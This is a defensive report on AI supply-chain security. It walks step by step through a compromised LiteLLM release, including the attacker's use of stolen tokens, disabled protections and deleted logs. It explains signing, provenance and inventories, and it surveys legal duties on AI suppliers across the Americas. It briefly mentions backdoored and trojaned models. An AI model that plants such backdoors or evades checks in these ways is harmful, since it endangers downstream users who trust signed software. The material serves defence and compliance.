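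Leaving a supplier permanently also involves moving stored data and retraining staff, which a morning's rehearsal doesn't test. The insurer can test this by moving one small service completely to the new supplier and timing the move. If that takes six weeks and the insurer has ten similar services to move one after another, it needs 60 weeks, far more than the 180 days the Department of War allowed for removing Claude. It would have to move several services at once, or reduce the number that depend on a single supplier before anyone sets a deadline.

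## Inventories, signatures and provenance records

An inventory lists the components that an organisation uses, while signatures and provenance records are evidence about a single component. People often treat this evidence as proof that a component is safe, but it can support four separate claims:

| Claim | Evidence for it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This file is unchanged | A matching hash | The supplier published a bad file |
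| This party approved it | A valid signature | Somebody else used the party's key or account |
| It was built from this source | A provenance record | The source is malicious, or the customer never checked which source it was |
| It is safe | Tests and reviews, for whatever they cover | Anything they don't cover, such as a backdoor with an unknown trigger |

A signature also supports the first claim, because it stops matching if anyone changes the file after signing. But the component may still be malware even if a customer has confirmed the first three claims.

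### The LiteLLM release of 21 October 2026

After attackers published malicious versions of the AI gateway LiteLLM in March, the project rebuilt its release process. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists the new protections: a private repository for releases, PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, signed container images, immutable image tags, and a publishing account tied to one laptop in the office. Dholakia and Jaff wanted customers to be able to check that a release came from LiteLLM, even if someone had stolen its publishing credentials.

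On 21 October, LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published malware as version 1.107.0. Ankura (2026) notes that nobody has established a link to the March attack.

The cause was a key that LiteLLM had failed to cancel, as Jensen and Wang explain in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (2026). On 27 May someone at the company put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. LiteLLM noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key.

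On 10 October an attacker used that key to enter the agent system and found a GitHub token. The agents needed a token to propose code changes, but this one belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried all the owner's permissions. GitHub doesn't ask for a second login factor when someone uses such a token, even for sensitive changes. The attacker then ran workflows (automated jobs) in internal repositories to collect more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights.

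The attacker used the three accounts for different jobs. They first proposed a change that would make the release repository fetch its code from elsewhere, but couldn't get approval to merge it. They then used the owner's token to switch off the repository's protections and push the change directly. They started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*, the attacker used a third account to delete the workflow records, which left investigators with fewer logs.

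Normally the account tied to the office laptop had to approve each release. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule earlier that week to issue bug fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release between them. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway with the owner's token. They believe the attacker used separate accounts to make the audit logs look normal.

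LiteLLM first suspected that the attacker had exploited a recently patched flaw and taken the tokens from logs. The company has since replaced that explanation with the one about the uncancelled key.

### How long customers were exposed

The malicious Python package was available on PyPI for about 1 hour 43 minutes, from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. The malicious container images stayed up longer because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to its Docker account. GitHub's container registry and Docker Hub both started serving the images at 11:46. According to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso*, GitHub's registry stopped at 13:51 and Docker Hub at 14:20.

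The tags `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` also pointed to the bad image, so customers could receive it without requesting version 1.107.0. Customers who used LiteLLM's private enterprise registry were unaffected.

Several security companies spotted the release within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid, but LiteLLM learned of it only shortly before 13:00. Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, put downloads at about 49,000, as Martin reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026).

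### Which checks would have rejected it

The attacker's change made the genuine release workflow fetch code from `Berri-AI/litellm` instead of the real repository, `BerriAI/litellm`, which has no hyphen. Help Net Security reports that the build records for the container image listed the false name as the source.

| Verification rule | Result for version 1.107.0 |
|---|---|
| The file's hash matches the one in the registry | Accept |
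| LiteLLM's key signed the image | Accept |
| LiteLLM's release workflow signed the image | Probably accept |
| The build record lists exactly `BerriAI/litellm` as the source | Reject |
| The package contains nothing that the official source doesn't explain | Reject |
| The customer has already approved this exact hash | Reject, as with any new release |

The rules that accept the release all do so because it came from LiteLLM. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from the developers of a rival gateway, argues that if only the build pipeline can publish, an attacker can't use a compromised developer account to publish malware. The October attack is a counterexample, because the attacker used developers' accounts to control the pipeline.

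Checking the source name would have caught the release only if the check required an exact match. A person reading the record could easily overlook the hyphen, and a loose rule that accepted any repository with "litellm" in its name would have let the release through. A more careful attacker might have passed even an exact check. If a workflow writes the source name into the record, anyone who can edit the workflow can enter the correct name while fetching different code.

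Comparing the package with its source is harder to evade. The official source code for version 1.107.0 was clean, but the attacker added three files to the package: `cook.pth`, `cook.py` and `sitecustomize.py`. A customer could have found them by unzipping the package without running it. Some differences are normal, since packages often contain compiled files that aren't in the source, but an unexplained file that runs whenever Python starts is a good reason to stop an update. This check takes work for every release, and it would have missed the malware if the attacker had also put it in the official source.

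### The change to keyless signing

LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October and switched from a stored key to keyless signing on 15 November. Each run of the release workflow now gets a short-lived certificate from Sigstore, a free signing service, and a public log records the signature. This leaves no long-term key for an attacker to copy and use months later.

Keyless signing would probably not have stopped the October release. LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* tells customers to check that the certificate belongs to a particular workflow file on the main branch of the release repository. This check identifies where the workflow is stored but not whether somebody has tampered with it, because an altered workflow on the same branch would receive the same identity.

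Customers now have to apply different rules depending on the date of the image:

- Before version 1.83.0: LiteLLM did not sign its images.
- From version 1.83.0 until the release of version 1.107.0 on 21 October: trust the original key.
- From 24 October to 15 November: trust the replacement key.
- From version 1.111.0-dev.3 on 15 November: check the workflow's identity. This includes later patches to older versions.

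A signature from the original key on any image published after the attack deserves no trust.

None of this has any effect until the customer's systems refuse images that fail the check. On Kubernetes, software that many organisations use to run containers, an administrator has to install Sigstore's Policy Controller, enter the exact workflow identity and switch on enforcement for the part of the system where LiteLLM runs. If the administrator also lists the replacement key, an image passes when either the key or the identity matches, so the administrator should remove the key once no older images remain. The sample rule in the guide covers only images under LiteLLM's own registry address, so an organisation that copies images to an internal registry needs another rule for the internal address.

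According to LiteLLM, Google's Binary Authorization can't check keyless signatures, and Amazon's cloud has no built-in way to check them at deployment. Customers there can run the check in their deployment pipeline instead. They should then deploy the image by its digest (its hash), because a tag can be reassigned to a different image. For the same reason, according to Debian's copy of the documentation for the signing tool cosign, publishers should always sign a digest rather than a tag.

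### What SLSA levels add

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public standard for provenance records. LiteLLM announced after the March attack that it was adding SLSA provenance to its pipeline. The standard's build levels describe how hard it is to forge a record:

| Build level | What the supplier does | What this makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publishes a record of how it built the software | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong version |
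| 2 | Uses a hosted build service that creates and signs the record | Changing the file or the record after the build |
| 3 | Uses a service that also isolates builds and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps | Forging the record from inside a compromised build |

A high level doesn't mean that the software is good. In October the attacker gave a real build service real instructions, and even a level 3 service would have carried them out and signed an accurate record of the result. The higher level makes the record more reliable for a customer who compares it with what they expected. The comparison has five steps:

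1. Check the signature on the provenance record.
2. Check that the hash in the record matches the downloaded file.
3. Check that the build service is one the organisation accepts.
4. Compare the source repository and workflow with values that someone wrote down beforehand.
5. Refuse the file if any check fails or the record is missing.

Most of the benefit comes from the fourth step, which a supplier can't do for the customer. The customer has to find the correct repository name from a trustworthy source and update it when a project moves. If the tool instead takes the expected value from the first release it processes, the value will be wrong when that release is malicious.

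SLSA also has a source track, which covers how a project controls changes to its code. Two-person review is useful, but LiteLLM's attacker had three people's tokens. Approval from a separate physical device protects better, provided nobody can use a stolen token to switch off the requirement.

### Signing a model

A model usually consists of several files, so a signature on the weights alone would leave the chat template and configuration unprotected. The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing tool deals with this in four steps:

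1. The publisher computes a hash for each file in the model's folder.
2. The tool puts the hashes in a list, called a manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest, with either a stored key or a keyless certificate.
4. The customer recomputes the hashes and checks them against the signed manifest before loading the model.

If someone adds ten lines to the chat template after signing, the signature check fails even though the weights are intact. But a signature doesn't protect against a dishonest publisher. The account that distributed the Mir2k models could have put a valid signature on its own trojan. A signature on a fine-tuned model also proves nothing about the base model.

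To benefit from signatures, an organisation has to decide which signing identity it expects for each model, because a check that accepts any valid signature would accept a model signed by anyone. It also has to verify the signature before the loading software opens any file, since a malicious pickle file runs its code as it loads.

An organisation can sign an unsigned model itself when it approves a copy for its internal store. The hypothetical insurer's servers could then refuse to load any model that the insurer hasn't signed, whether or not the original publisher signed it. The insurer's signature means only that it approved those exact files. Computing the hashes for a 140 GB model takes more than two minutes at 1 GB per second, so if a service often starts new copies, the organisation may prefer to check the model once and then store it where the service can't change it.

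### What an SBOM or AIBOM contains

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the software components in a product, and an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds its models and datasets. The US government's 2021 minimum elements for an SBOM include the supplier, name, version and other identifiers of each component, how the components depend on each other, who wrote the SBOM, and when. In August 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a draft revision that added each component's hash and licence, the tool that made the SBOM, and the stage at which the tool made it.

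The stage at which an SBOM is made matters because the software's contents can change during a build. An SBOM made from LiteLLM's official source code for version 1.107.0 would have described clean software. One made from the finished image could have listed the right package and version, but a tool that reads only package names would still have missed the three malicious files. An accurate SBOM may therefore not help identify a malicious component until somebody announces which version is bad.

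The two common inventory formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, can describe a model as a component with its own model card, which summarises the model's purpose, training and limits. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, began as a way to record software licences, and version 3.0 added separate profiles for AI and datasets. Either will do for most buyers, and the choice matters less than whether their search tool can read the files their suppliers send.

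An entry for the insurer's search model might contain the following, with invented values:

| Field | Entry | What it helps to find |
|---|---|---|
| Name and type | claims-search, machine-learning model | Every product that contains the model |
| Supplier | Example Models Ltd | Other models from the same supplier |
| Version | Revision 4f2c91e | Copies of a revision that turns out to be bad |
| Hash | SHA-256, 9b1e07… | Copies under another name |
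| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Uses that the licence forbids |
| Parent model | example-base 2.1 | Models that may have inherited a backdoor |
| Training data | Unknown, because the supplier doesn't disclose it | Models that may contain poisoned data |
| Loading software | Transformers 5.3.0 | Systems with a flaw in the loader |

Writing "unknown" in an inventory field is more useful than leaving it blank. If a dataset is reported to be poisoned, the insurer needs to know whether the model didn't use it or whether nobody can tell.

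### Whether inventories are complete

The SBOM for even one application can be long. Chainguard's *litellm* page publishes one for the company's own build of the LiteLLM image, and it lists 454 packages. Some come from npm, although LiteLLM is a Python program. Nobody could maintain such a list by hand, so its accuracy depends on the tool that generates it. If a tool missed 1% of packages at random, it would leave out four or five from this image. An organisation searching for a bad package present in 100 such images would expect to miss it in one of them.

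Components inside other products are harder to find. The security company Check Point warned that LiteLLM is built into many other AI platforms, so it may be running where nobody deliberately installed it, according to Cybernews' *Hackers could steal OpenAI, Anthropic keys through LiteLLM bugs*. A buyer can ask those platforms' vendors for SBOMs, but a hosted supplier's SBOM usually covers its product rather than every tool its staff use, such as Mercor's copy of LiteLLM.

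Adoption also looks low. Most organisations in the World Economic Forum's survey hadn't fully mapped even their digital suppliers, which is easier than listing every component. Customers also don't necessarily check published hashes, as Nguyen and colleagues found with flagged models.

### How long it takes to find a bad version

An inventory reduces risk only if it helps the organisation act sooner. An organisation can test this by timing how long it takes to find every system running a named bad version. Help Net Security reports that in October, about four and a half hours after data left victims' systems, the attacker began testing which AI models the stolen Amazon cloud keys could reach, so customers had roughly that long to act.

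For a system infected at 11:40 UTC, that deadline was about 16:10 UTC. A customer that first heard of the attack when PyPI blocked the package at 13:23 had less than three hours to find the system and cancel its keys. By the deadline, it was 18:10 in the hypothetical insurer's Frankfurt and Johannesburg offices and 19:10 in Riyadh. If the insurer's plan was to email every team and wait for answers, some of the people it needed would have gone home.

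Suppose the insurer has 300 container images and its inventory covers 90% of them. The insurer can search those 270 in minutes, but two people have to inspect the other 30. At 15 minutes per image, they need 3 hours 45 minutes and miss the deadline. Raising coverage to 95% halves the manual work to 15 images, which the same two people can inspect within two hours.

The search also has to cover machines that no longer exist. The attacker tested keys taken from build machines, which often exist for only a few minutes. An inventory of what is running at 14:00 would miss a build that installed the malware at noon, so the organisation needs a history of what each machine installed and which keys it could access.

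Menow's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 compromis* notes that a `latest` tag in a configuration file doesn't show which image started. The inventory should record the image's digest each time a container starts.

Checking for the malware could trigger it. The usual command for checking a Python package's version, `pip show`, starts Python, which ran the malicious code in any infected environment. Searching stored records, or reading the disk without starting Python, avoids this. LiteLLM also warned that the absence of the malicious files doesn't prove that a system is clean, according to IT-Administrator.

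The insurer can practise this search twice a year. Somebody could pick a package version that a few systems installed the previous month and ask the security team to find all of those systems. The organiser should keep a separate list of some of them, including a short-lived build machine and a vendor's product, to see what the search misses. In a real attack, even a fast search would leave the attacker with the keys from any system it missed.

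Organisations should measure response time until the exposed keys no longer work. In May, LiteLLM identified the keys it needed to cancel, but it left one active, which was enough to cause the October attack.

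## Legal duties in the Americas

The United States, Canada, Brazil, Chile and Mexico have no single law on AI supply chains. An organisation has to assemble its duties from rules on privacy, cybersecurity, finance and government purchasing, most of which never mention AI. These rules differ in force:

- Binding law: a statute, or a regulation that an agency makes under one. Breaking it can lead to a fine, a court order or a lawsuit.
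- Supervisory expectation: a regulator's published view of good practice. It isn't law, but examiners usually compare a company's conduct with it.
- Procurement condition: a term that a government puts in its contracts. It binds only companies that sell to that government, and often their subcontractors.
- Voluntary framework: advice that nobody has to follow, such as the eight-country guidance on AI supply chains, unless a contract requires it.

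In each jurisdiction, an organisation deploying AI needs to know who remains responsible when a supplier fails, what the contract must contain, how soon incidents must be reported, and whether data may leave the country.

### New York's rule for financial companies

The United States has no general federal law, so duties depend on the sector and the state. For the hypothetical insurer's New York office, the main source of these duties is the Cybersecurity Regulation of the New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS), usually called Part 500. It legally binds the banks, insurers and other financial companies that the department licenses.

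Part 500 requires a written policy on outside service providers. The company has to identify its providers, assess the risk from each, set minimum security standards and check periodically that the providers still meet them. Where relevant, the company's due diligence or contracts must also cover access controls, encryption, the provider's promises about its security, and its duty to report incidents to the company.

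In October 2025 the department published a letter on how companies should manage these providers. Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) Clarifies Expectations* (2025) notes that the letter covers the relationship from due diligence to its end and previews how examiners will assess it. The letter suggests contract terms on acceptable uses of AI and on whether a supplier may train models on the company's data. Inside Privacy's *NYDFS Publishes Industry Guidance on Managing Cyber Risks* points out that the letter adds no new requirements. It sets out how the department expects companies to comply with Part 500, which is binding. An insurer without a clause on model training hasn't necessarily broken Part 500, but it should be ready to explain the omission. It can't pass responsibility for its compliance to the supplier.

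The company has 72 hours to notify the department after it determines that a reportable incident has occurred. The original 2017 rule, reproduced by the state bar association (NYSBA), already set this deadline, and a 2023 amendment clarified that it also covers incidents at a service provider. A supplier breach is generally reportable only if it is likely to materially harm the company's operations, involves ransomware in a material part of the company's systems, or requires the company to notify another government body. A separate New York law gives companies 30 days from discovering a breach to tell affected residents.

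The last of the 2023 amendments took effect on 1 November 2025. They require companies to keep an inventory of their systems and to use multi-factor login for almost everyone who uses them. A company could also use the inventory to record which systems contain AI and who supplies it, though the rule doesn't require an AIBOM.

Regulators in about half the US states expect insurers to vet outside AI systems and seek audit rights over them, under a model bulletin adopted from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. New York has its own guidance on AI from outside vendors, but it covers underwriting and pricing rather than claims.

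### Federal guidance for banks

The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervise most US banks. Their June 2023 guidance on outside suppliers replaced each agency's earlier version and covers all third-party relationships, according to Jenner & Block's *Fintech Focus*. The guidance sets out supervisory expectations. A bank remains responsible for work it hands to a supplier, and its contract should cover matters such as audits, data use, subcontractors, incident notice and termination.

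The guidance may change. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) gives four industry groups' joint recommendations on the future of third-party risk management. These proposals come from the companies that the agencies supervise and their partners, and they don't change what examiners expect today.

The agencies have already loosened their guidance on models. On 17 April 2026 they replaced their 2011 framework, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) explains. The replacement is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance*. The new version covers vendors' products, but the ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that it sets no enforceable standards and that the agencies won't criticise a bank for not complying.

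The new guidance also leaves out the kinds of AI that banks are now adopting fastest. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so a bank can use it for a rented fraud-scoring model but not for a rented chatbot. The 2023 guidance still applies to both, because both come from an outside supplier.

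Incident reporting is stricter. A binding rule requires a bank to notify its main federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious computer-security incident has occurred. A company that provides certain services to banks must also tell its bank customers as soon as possible about an incident likely to disrupt those services for four hours or more. None of these banking rules applies to the insurer.

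### Listed companies and health data

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires public companies to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains that the four days start when the company decides that the incident is material. The company can't delay that decision unreasonably. The disclosure, made under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect.

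This binding rule covers systems a company uses as well as those it owns, so a breach at an AI supplier can trigger it. The rule doesn't prescribe contract terms, but a company that can't get facts from its supplier will struggle to judge whether the incident is material.

Financial trade groups want the SEC to withdraw the requirement. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, argues that companies' other disclosure duties already cover material incidents. The SEC has also received a joint petition for the same change. In May 2026 the commission proposed simplifying its reporting rules more generally, according to PLI's *Two Major ACT (Advance, Clarify and Transform) Proposed Rules*. Petitions and proposals don't suspend a rule, so companies should plan to meet the four-business-day deadline unless the SEC changes it.

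Health data has the most specific contract requirements. Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a binding federal law, a hospital or health insurer must sign a "business associate agreement" before a supplier handles identifiable patient data on its behalf. The agreement has to:

- limit how the supplier may use and disclose the data
- require safeguards and reports of any breach
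- hold subcontractors to the same restrictions
- require the supplier to return or destroy the data at the end, where feasible

A hospital that sends patient notes to a hosted model without this agreement breaks the law even if no data leaks. Shadow AI is therefore a particular problem in healthcare, because an employee's personal chatbot account won't be covered by one.

After a breach, the supplier must tell the hospital without unreasonable delay and within 60 days. The hospital has the same limit for telling patients. A contract can set a shorter deadline for the supplier.

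HIPAA generally doesn't cover car, home or life insurers, so it may not apply to the medical reports in the insurer's injury claims. Part 500 still protects those reports in New York.

### Sending data out of the United States

Most US rules let a company send data abroad, but a Department of Justice rule has restricted some transfers since April 2025. It covers transfers of large collections of sensitive data about Americans, such as health data on more than 10,000 people, to countries including China and Russia. A company may give a supplier from one of those countries access to such data only if the company meets federal security requirements meant to keep the supplier from reading the data.

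The rule could apply if the New York office sent 10,001 claimants' medical reports to a model hosted by a Chinese company. It has exemptions, including one for some financial services, but an ordinary outsourcing contract may not qualify. Running a downloaded Chinese model locally would avoid that transfer.

### Terms in federal contracts

Companies that sell AI to the US government also face procurement conditions. An April 2025 memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, M-25-22, requires agencies to stop contractors from training publicly or commercially available AI on non-public government data without explicit consent. Agencies must also protect themselves against dependence on one supplier, for example through terms on moving data and models elsewhere. These terms bind a supplier once they are in its contract.

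Under a standard clause, defence contractors usually also have to report cyber incidents affecting certain military information within 72 hours of discovery. They have to watch for exclusion orders too, like those against Anthropic and DeepSeek. Subcontracts can pass these duties on to suppliers, so an AI company that never deals with the government may still find these terms in a customer's contract.

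### What NIST asks about suppliers

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes two relevant documents. Both are voluntary.

The AI Risk Management Framework, from 2023, has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Three of them deal directly with suppliers. Under "govern", an organisation should have policies for third-party software and data, and a contingency plan for failures in high-risk outside systems. Under "map", it should identify the risks of every component, including legal risks such as copyright infringement. Under "manage", it should keep monitoring suppliers' components, including pre-trained models, after deployment.

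The Cyber AI Profile, which NIST published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Under that framework, organisations should rank suppliers by importance, put security requirements in contracts, include suppliers in incident planning, and prepare for the end of the relationship. The draft extends these practices to the origins of models and training data. It also covers how to use AI for cyber defence and how to protect against attackers who use AI.

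Neither document sets a deadline, restricts transfers abroad or prescribes a contract. They are more useful as checklists for finding missing controls than as evidence of legal compliance. A customer can make parts of them binding by writing them into a contract. A clause that requires notice before a model change is much clearer than "the supplier shall follow NIST", which is too vague to enforce easily.

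Three major bills before Congress would create a frontier AI regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). None had become law by early December. Their duties would fall mainly on developers, so an organisation that deploys AI would be most affected if the government blocked a model it relied on.

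### Canada's financial guidelines

The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises Canada's banks and federally regulated insurers. Its guidelines set supervisory expectations that these institutions are meant to follow. The new US guidance on models carries no such expectation.

OSFI's Guideline B-10, in force since May 2024, covers all third parties. An institution remains accountable for whatever it outsources, and should apply more scrutiny where a failure would do more damage. For high-risk and critical suppliers, B-10 lists what a contract should contain, including security, ownership of data, subcontracting, audit rights, incident notice, business continuity and termination. Institutions should also consider whether they depend too heavily on one supplier or region, and have an exit plan for critical arrangements. Under a separate OSFI advisory, they should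 report serious technology and cyber incidents within 24 hours, including those at their suppliers.

OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, applies to banks, life insurers, and property and casualty insurers. It covers every model, whether the institution built or bought it, according to Torys' *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23 for AI governance* (2025). Institutions should keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each and manage it from design or purchase to retirement.

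US bank regulators have excluded generative AI from their model guidance, while Canada's OSFI has widened its own, partly because of AI. If the insurer's Toronto office is federally regulated, it should expect to add the claims assistant to its model inventory by May, even though the New York office faces no equivalent rule for the same software.

### Canadian privacy law and Bill C-8

Under Canada's main federal privacy law for businesses, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), a company remains responsible for personal data that it sends to a supplier for processing. It must use a contract or other means to secure comparable protection. PIPEDA lets companies send data outside Canada, but the Privacy Commissioner expects them to tell people about it. If a breach creates a real risk of significant harm, the company must notify the commissioner and the people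 affected as soon as feasible.

Quebec's private-sector privacy law is stricter. A company's contract with a supplier must be in writing, limit the use of personal data to the agreed service and prevent the supplier from keeping the data afterwards. The supplier must report any breach of confidentiality to the company without delay. Before personal data leaves Quebec, the company must assess whether the data will be adequately protected, then cover the transfer in a written agreement.

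The Quebec rule covers data that leaves the province, even if it stays in Canada. If the insurer handles claims from Montreal on a server in Toronto, it needs an assessment for that transfer.

Canada's Bill C-8, which adds cybersecurity duties for critical infrastructure, received royal assent on 15 June 2026 (Government of Canada, 2026). Its changes to telecommunications law took effect immediately, but most duties in the new Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act will not be binding until the government issues a further order, as Osler's *Canada's Bill C-8* explains.

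Once in force, the Act will require designated operators in fields such as banking, energy and transport to deal with supply chain risks as soon as they identify them. Operators will also have to report incidents within a time limit that regulations will set, at most 72 hours. Insurance isn't on the Act's list of vital services, but the insurer could still be affected if a bank or telecoms company it supplies asks for new contract terms.

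### Brazil

Under Brazil's general data protection law, the Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados (LGPD), the company that decides how to use personal data remains responsible for it. A supplier that breaks the law or ignores the company's lawful instructions can share liability. A claimant could therefore sue an insurer over a breach at its AI supplier, and the insurer could then try to recover the supplier's share of the cost.

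The LGPD doesn't prescribe a full list of terms for every supplier contract, but its rules for transfers abroad are more demanding. Data may leave Brazil if the destination has adequate protection or the company uses another permitted basis, such as standard clauses from the data protection authority, the ANPD, which companies must use unchanged. If the São Paulo office sends claim files to a model hosted in the United States, the supplier's ordinary data agreement may not be enough, even if it has strong security terms.

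A company has three business days to notify the ANPD and the people affected once it learns that an incident involves personal data and could cause significant risk or harm.

Brazil's central bank has separate binding rules for banks and payment companies that use outside data processing or cloud services. These institutions remain responsible for the service and must tell the central bank about an important contract within ten days of signing it. The contract must name the countries where the supplier may store or process data, allow the central bank access, require notice of subcontracting, and provide for data to be transferred and deleted when the contract ends. Institutions need permission before using a supplier in a country whose authorities have no cooperation agreement with the central bank.

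An important hosted AI service could fall under these rules because it runs on someone else's servers. The insurer itself has a different regulator, SUSEP, which has its own cybersecurity requirements.

Brazil's general AI bill, PL 2338/2023, isn't law. The Senate had approved it, but the Chamber of Deputies was still discussing it in October, according to the Senate's official news service (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). On 5 November, a Chamber committee was waiting for its lead member's opinion, and no vote was scheduled (The Rio Times, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, 2026).

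If the Chamber changes the bill, it has to go back to the Senate. Under the Senate's text, most of the law would start 730 days after publication. Even if Brazil published it on 1 January 2027, most duties wouldn't begin until the start of 2029. Companies should follow the bill's progress, but redesigning contracts around a draft would be premature.

### Chile and Mexico

Chile's cybersecurity law has the shortest reporting deadline in this comparison. Its incident duties have applied since March 2025 to providers of essential services, including energy, telecoms, banking and healthcare, and to other operators that the government designates as vital. These organisations must send the national response team an early alert within three hours of learning of an incident with significant effects. A fuller report is due within 72 hours, or 24 if the incident disrupts an essential service at a vital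 operator.

Congress has delayed the start of Chile's new data protection law, Law 21.719, from 1 December 2026 to 15 October 2027, as El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) reports. Diario Financiero's *Estos son los cinco consejeros que propuso Kast al Congreso* confirms that the official gazette has published the delay, which had to happen before the original start date for the delay to take effect. The government has proposed five people to lead the new data protection agency, its third attempt to fill the posts. They need the votes of two-thirds of senators, so companies may have to prepare without much official guidance.

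Chile's 1999 data law remains binding until October 2027. An opinion column, El Mostrador's *El cibercrimen no espera el calendario regulatorio* (2026), points out that the law already requires confidentiality, careful handling and respect for the purpose of the data. A company that has a supplier process data on its behalf must put the conditions of use in writing. The new law adds a general duty to report breaches, a detailed system for transfers abroad and more detailed requirements for supplier contracts.

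The new law will also require an impact assessment before a company starts high-risk processing, such as large-scale processing or automated decisions with serious legal effects. This obligation comes from the postponed law, so it won't apply until the law takes effect, although another column, El Mostrador's *Ley de Datos Personales* (2026), argues that no postponement removes it. The column is right that companies won't be able to excuse a missing assessment by saying the agency isn't fully set up, since consulting the agency is optional. It also says that only smaller companies can receive a written warning instead of a fine during the first year, so a large company should be ready on the day the law takes effect.

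Mexico replaced its private-sector data protection law in March 2025 and moved enforcement from an independent institute to a government ministry. Under the new law, a company remains responsible when a supplier processes data for it. The company must tell people immediately about a breach that significantly affects their rights, but has no general duty to notify the regulator. It can send personal data to a foreign supplier that acts on its instructions without getting people's consent, but it usually needs consent if the recipient will use the data for its own purposes, such as training its own models.

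### The four questions compared

The table gives the main rule in each case. A company may fall under several rows at once.

| Jurisdiction and force | Who remains responsible? | What must the contract contain? | How soon must someone report? | May data leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York financial company (binding law) | The company | Security terms and incident notice, where relevant | 72 hours after determining that a reportable incident occurred | Yes, subject to the federal rule on sensitive data |
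| US bank (supervisory expectation, except for reporting) | The bank | Terms suited to the risk, such as audits, data use and termination | 36 hours, under binding law | Yes, subject to the same federal rule |
| US public company (binding law) | The company, for its disclosure | Nothing specific | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material | The SEC rule doesn't restrict it |
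| US health data (binding law) | The hospital or health insurer, and the supplier for its own duties | A business associate agreement | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days | Yes, subject to the same federal rule |
| Canadian bank or insurer under OSFI (supervisory expectation) | The institution | For high-risk suppliers, the terms listed in B-10 | 24 hours | Yes, if the institution manages the risk and OSFI can get the records it needs |
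| Canada, PIPEDA (binding law) | The company | Comparable protection, by contract or other means | As soon as feasible | Yes |
| Quebec (binding law) | The company | Written limits on use and retention, and breach notice | Promptly, if there is a risk of serious injury | Yes, after an assessment and with a written agreement |
| Brazil, LGPD (binding law) | The company, sometimes jointly with the supplier | No full general list, but often standard clauses for transfers | Three business days | Yes, on a permitted basis |
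| Chile (binding law) | The company | Written conditions of use, with more from October 2027 | Three hours for essential services; personal data breaches from October 2027 | Yes, with detailed conditions from October 2027 |
| Mexico (binding law) | The company | Terms that keep the supplier to the company's instructions | Immediately, to the people affected | Yes, sometimes only with consent |

The deploying organisation remains responsible in every row. A supplier may owe compensation or a fine of its own, but choosing a well-known supplier doesn't transfer the customer's duties. None of these rules requires all AI data to stay in the country. A company that keeps everything on local servers may be paying to meet a requirement that doesn't exist, while overlooking the assessment or clauses the law does require.

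Deadlines that look similar can end on different days. Suppose the insurer learns at 16:00 on a Friday that a breach at its AI supplier has exposed the data of claimants in Toronto, New York and São Paulo, and immediately establishes that it must report in all three. OSFI expects a report by 16:00 on Saturday. The New York deadline is 16:00 on Monday, because the 72 hours include the weekend. Brazil's three business days end on Wednesday, unless there is a public holiday. If the insurer is listed in the United States and decides on Friday that the breach is material, it has until Thursday to tell investors.

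## Legal duties in Europe, the Middle East and Africa

The European Union has a general AI law, the AI Act, which places duties on both suppliers and the organisations that use their products. Elsewhere in the region, as in the Americas, an organisation's duties come mostly from privacy law, cybersecurity law and financial supervision. The EU has these too, and for now they affect most contracts with AI suppliers more than the AI Act does, because the EU has postponed the Act's strictest rules until December 2027.

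### Three roles in the AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes three main roles. A model provider develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the market. A system provider builds an AI system, or has one built, and sells it or starts using it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. The Act applies to providers anywhere in the world if they put a model or system on the EU market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

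One company can have two of these roles. The hypothetical insurer built its claims assistant around a rented model, so it is probably the assistant's provider as well as its deployer. If it had bought a finished product, it would be only a deployer.

Most of the duties depend on whether a system is "high-risk". The high-risk list includes systems for recruitment, credit scoring, and pricing life or health insurance, along with safety components of some regulated products. Claims handling isn't on the list, so the assistant is probably not high-risk. It would be high-risk if the insurer also used it to set health insurance premiums.

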